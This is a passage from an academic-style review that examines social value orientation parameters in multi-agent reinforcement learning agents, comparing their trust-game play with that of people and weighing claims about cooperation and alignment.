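| −15° | Competitive | −7.82° | Individualistic |
| 0° | Individualistic | −7.82° to 7.82° | Individualistic |
| 15° | Individualistic | 7.82° | Individualistic |
| 30° | Prosocial | 37.09° | Prosocial |
| 60° | Altruistic | 52.91° | Prosocial |

Like psychologists, Yang and colleagues calculate the angle from what people do. Their formula can't produce a negative angle, because it makes both players' rewards positive at every moment. They explain that competitive values do not arise because nobody in the crossing game gains by reducing the other player's reward. But in psychology, a competitive person will give up some of their own payoff to widen their lead. A driver who blocked a pedestrian out of spite would still get an angle between 0° and 90°, so the absence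 of competitive angles in these data is not evidence that none of the players were competitive.

### People and agents in the same trust game

Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022) compared learning agents with people directly in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*. Both played a five-turn version of the trust game that Samson and Zaleskiewicz used. Each turn, the first player (the investor) gets ten coins, and every coin sent to the second (the trustee) again becomes three. The human participants played thirty games, alternating between the two roles, against programs that became more generous if the participant was generous and greedier if the participant was greedy.

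The agents' reward had the three terms of Van Lange's model:

U = s + w_o o − w_i |s − o|

Proself agents had no weight on the other player's coins (w_o) or on inequality (w_i), and prosocial agents had random weights between 0 and 0.5 on both. One kind of agent used a neural network, and the other chose by recalling similar past situations.

| Difference between prosocial and proself players | People | Neural network | Memory-based agent |
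|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available coins sent | 15 points higher | 8 points higher | 3 points higher |
| Chance of keeping nearly everything as trustee on the last turn | 16 points lower | 34 points lower | 22 points lower |

The differences go in the same direction for people and agents, but their sizes don't match. Prosocial agents also fitted the choices of prosocial people no better than proself agents did, so the social terms did not help predict how prosocial people play.

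On the last turn, trustees return coins mainly because of the equality term. Returning a coin costs the trustee 1 and gives the investor 1, so a trustee who puts a weight of at most 0.5 on the investor's coins and has no concern for equality should return nothing. But if the trustee is ahead, each returned coin also narrows the gap by 2, so returning coins increases the trustee's reward when w_o + 2w_i is above 1. Only a quarter of the possible pairs of weights meet this condition, which is close to the differences of 34 and 22 points between prosocial and proself agents.

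Duggins and colleagues trace much of the poor fit to greedy partners. Prosocial people occasionally sent such a partner everything, then quickly went back to sending nothing when it didn't reciprocate, whereas prosocial agents kept sending small amounts. This also follows from the formula. In a single turn with a partner who returns nothing, each of the first two coins costs the investor 1, gives the partner 3 and narrows the gap between them by 4, which is worthwhile for five out of six prosocial agents. The third coin leaves the gap unchanged and is worthwhile for one in three. Any further coin widens the gap and is worthwhile for only one in 24. Most prosocial agents should therefore keep sending two or three coins, however often the partner returns nothing.

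The policy couldn't correct for this within a game. The agents saw only the turn number and how many coins they had, and an investor always starts a turn with ten, so it couldn't tell what its partner had returned earlier. Even a reward that included reciprocity would not have let an investor retaliate on the next turn.

The comparison also has weaknesses on the human side. Duggins and colleagues classified 115 people as prosocial and 83 as proself by asking them after the games whether they had tried to get a high score for both players or only for themselves. Their question resembles the older goal questions that Pletzer and colleagues excluded from their main estimate, and people may have answered it by recalling how they had just played. Duggins and colleagues also didn't fit the agents' weights to anyone's choices. They plan to fit weights for each participant and test whether these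 predict that person's orientation. That would be a better test of the model, because the weights would be estimated from behavior, as a slider score is.

### What simplicity can justify

McKee, Gemp and colleagues introduced the parameter as a general way to share reward and as a source of variety among agents. Neither purpose requires an accurate picture of people, so what the parameter leaves out is not a fault in itself. A designer who wants agents that clean the river, or practice partners that behave differently from one another, can judge the parameter by whether it produces them. The omissions also don't undermine the finding by McKee, Bai and Fiske that people saw agents at 45° as warmer than agents at 0°, since that depends on how the agents play and not on whether they resemble prosocial humans.

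Claims that the orientation parameter is useful still need a comparison with simpler methods. In Escape Room, one of Mohamed and colleagues' games, agents with an orientation can do worse than agents using a simpler rule. With five agents, three must pull a lever, losing 1 each, before anyone at the door can leave and receive 10. Agents that added the others' mean estimated reward to their own learned to do this as well as possible. Agents with an orientation reached only about half the best total when they had to estimate the others' rewards and the social term had a low weight. Whether an agent should pull depends on that weight as well as on its angle. If an agent at 45° has the deciding pull, it should pull only when the weight is above about 0.35, because its own reward counts once on its own and again within the social term.

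Mohamed and colleagues also included an agent at 0°, whose social term just adds more of its own reward. In Commons Harvest, this agent did best on a measure that combines total reward with equality. Without such a control, a researcher could easily attribute an improvement to concern for others when it came from a larger reward signal.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues also suggest that agents with an orientation could serve as a modeling tool for social psychology and help explain how human altruism emerged, a claim this defense doesn't cover. A simple model can be useful for this too, if what it leaves out makes little difference to the question. It might show, for example, how a small difference in concern for others grows into a division of labor between cleaners and eaters. It is much less suited to explaining why people cooperate with strangers, because the parameter leaves out expectations,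 which account for a good part of the link between orientation and cooperation.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a paper on social simulation, similarly argues that agents with interests of their own will produce social mechanisms, but not specifically human ones. It also objects to restarting the world after every episode, because this removes the pressure that creates social structure, and proposes training agents in games where reputations persist. McKee, Gemp and colleagues drew a new group of five after each episode, so their agents had little opportunity to build lasting reputations.

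Madhushani and colleagues suggest that orientation might capture some of what is needed to align agents with human values, since their agents learned cooperative policies in every game they tested. Cooperation in these games is weak evidence for that, because Baker's agents cooperated while giving no weight to others' rewards, and some of them did so by starving a third agent. A stronger test would put agents in situations where fairness, loyalty and the total reward favor different actions, and compare their choices with people's in the same situations.
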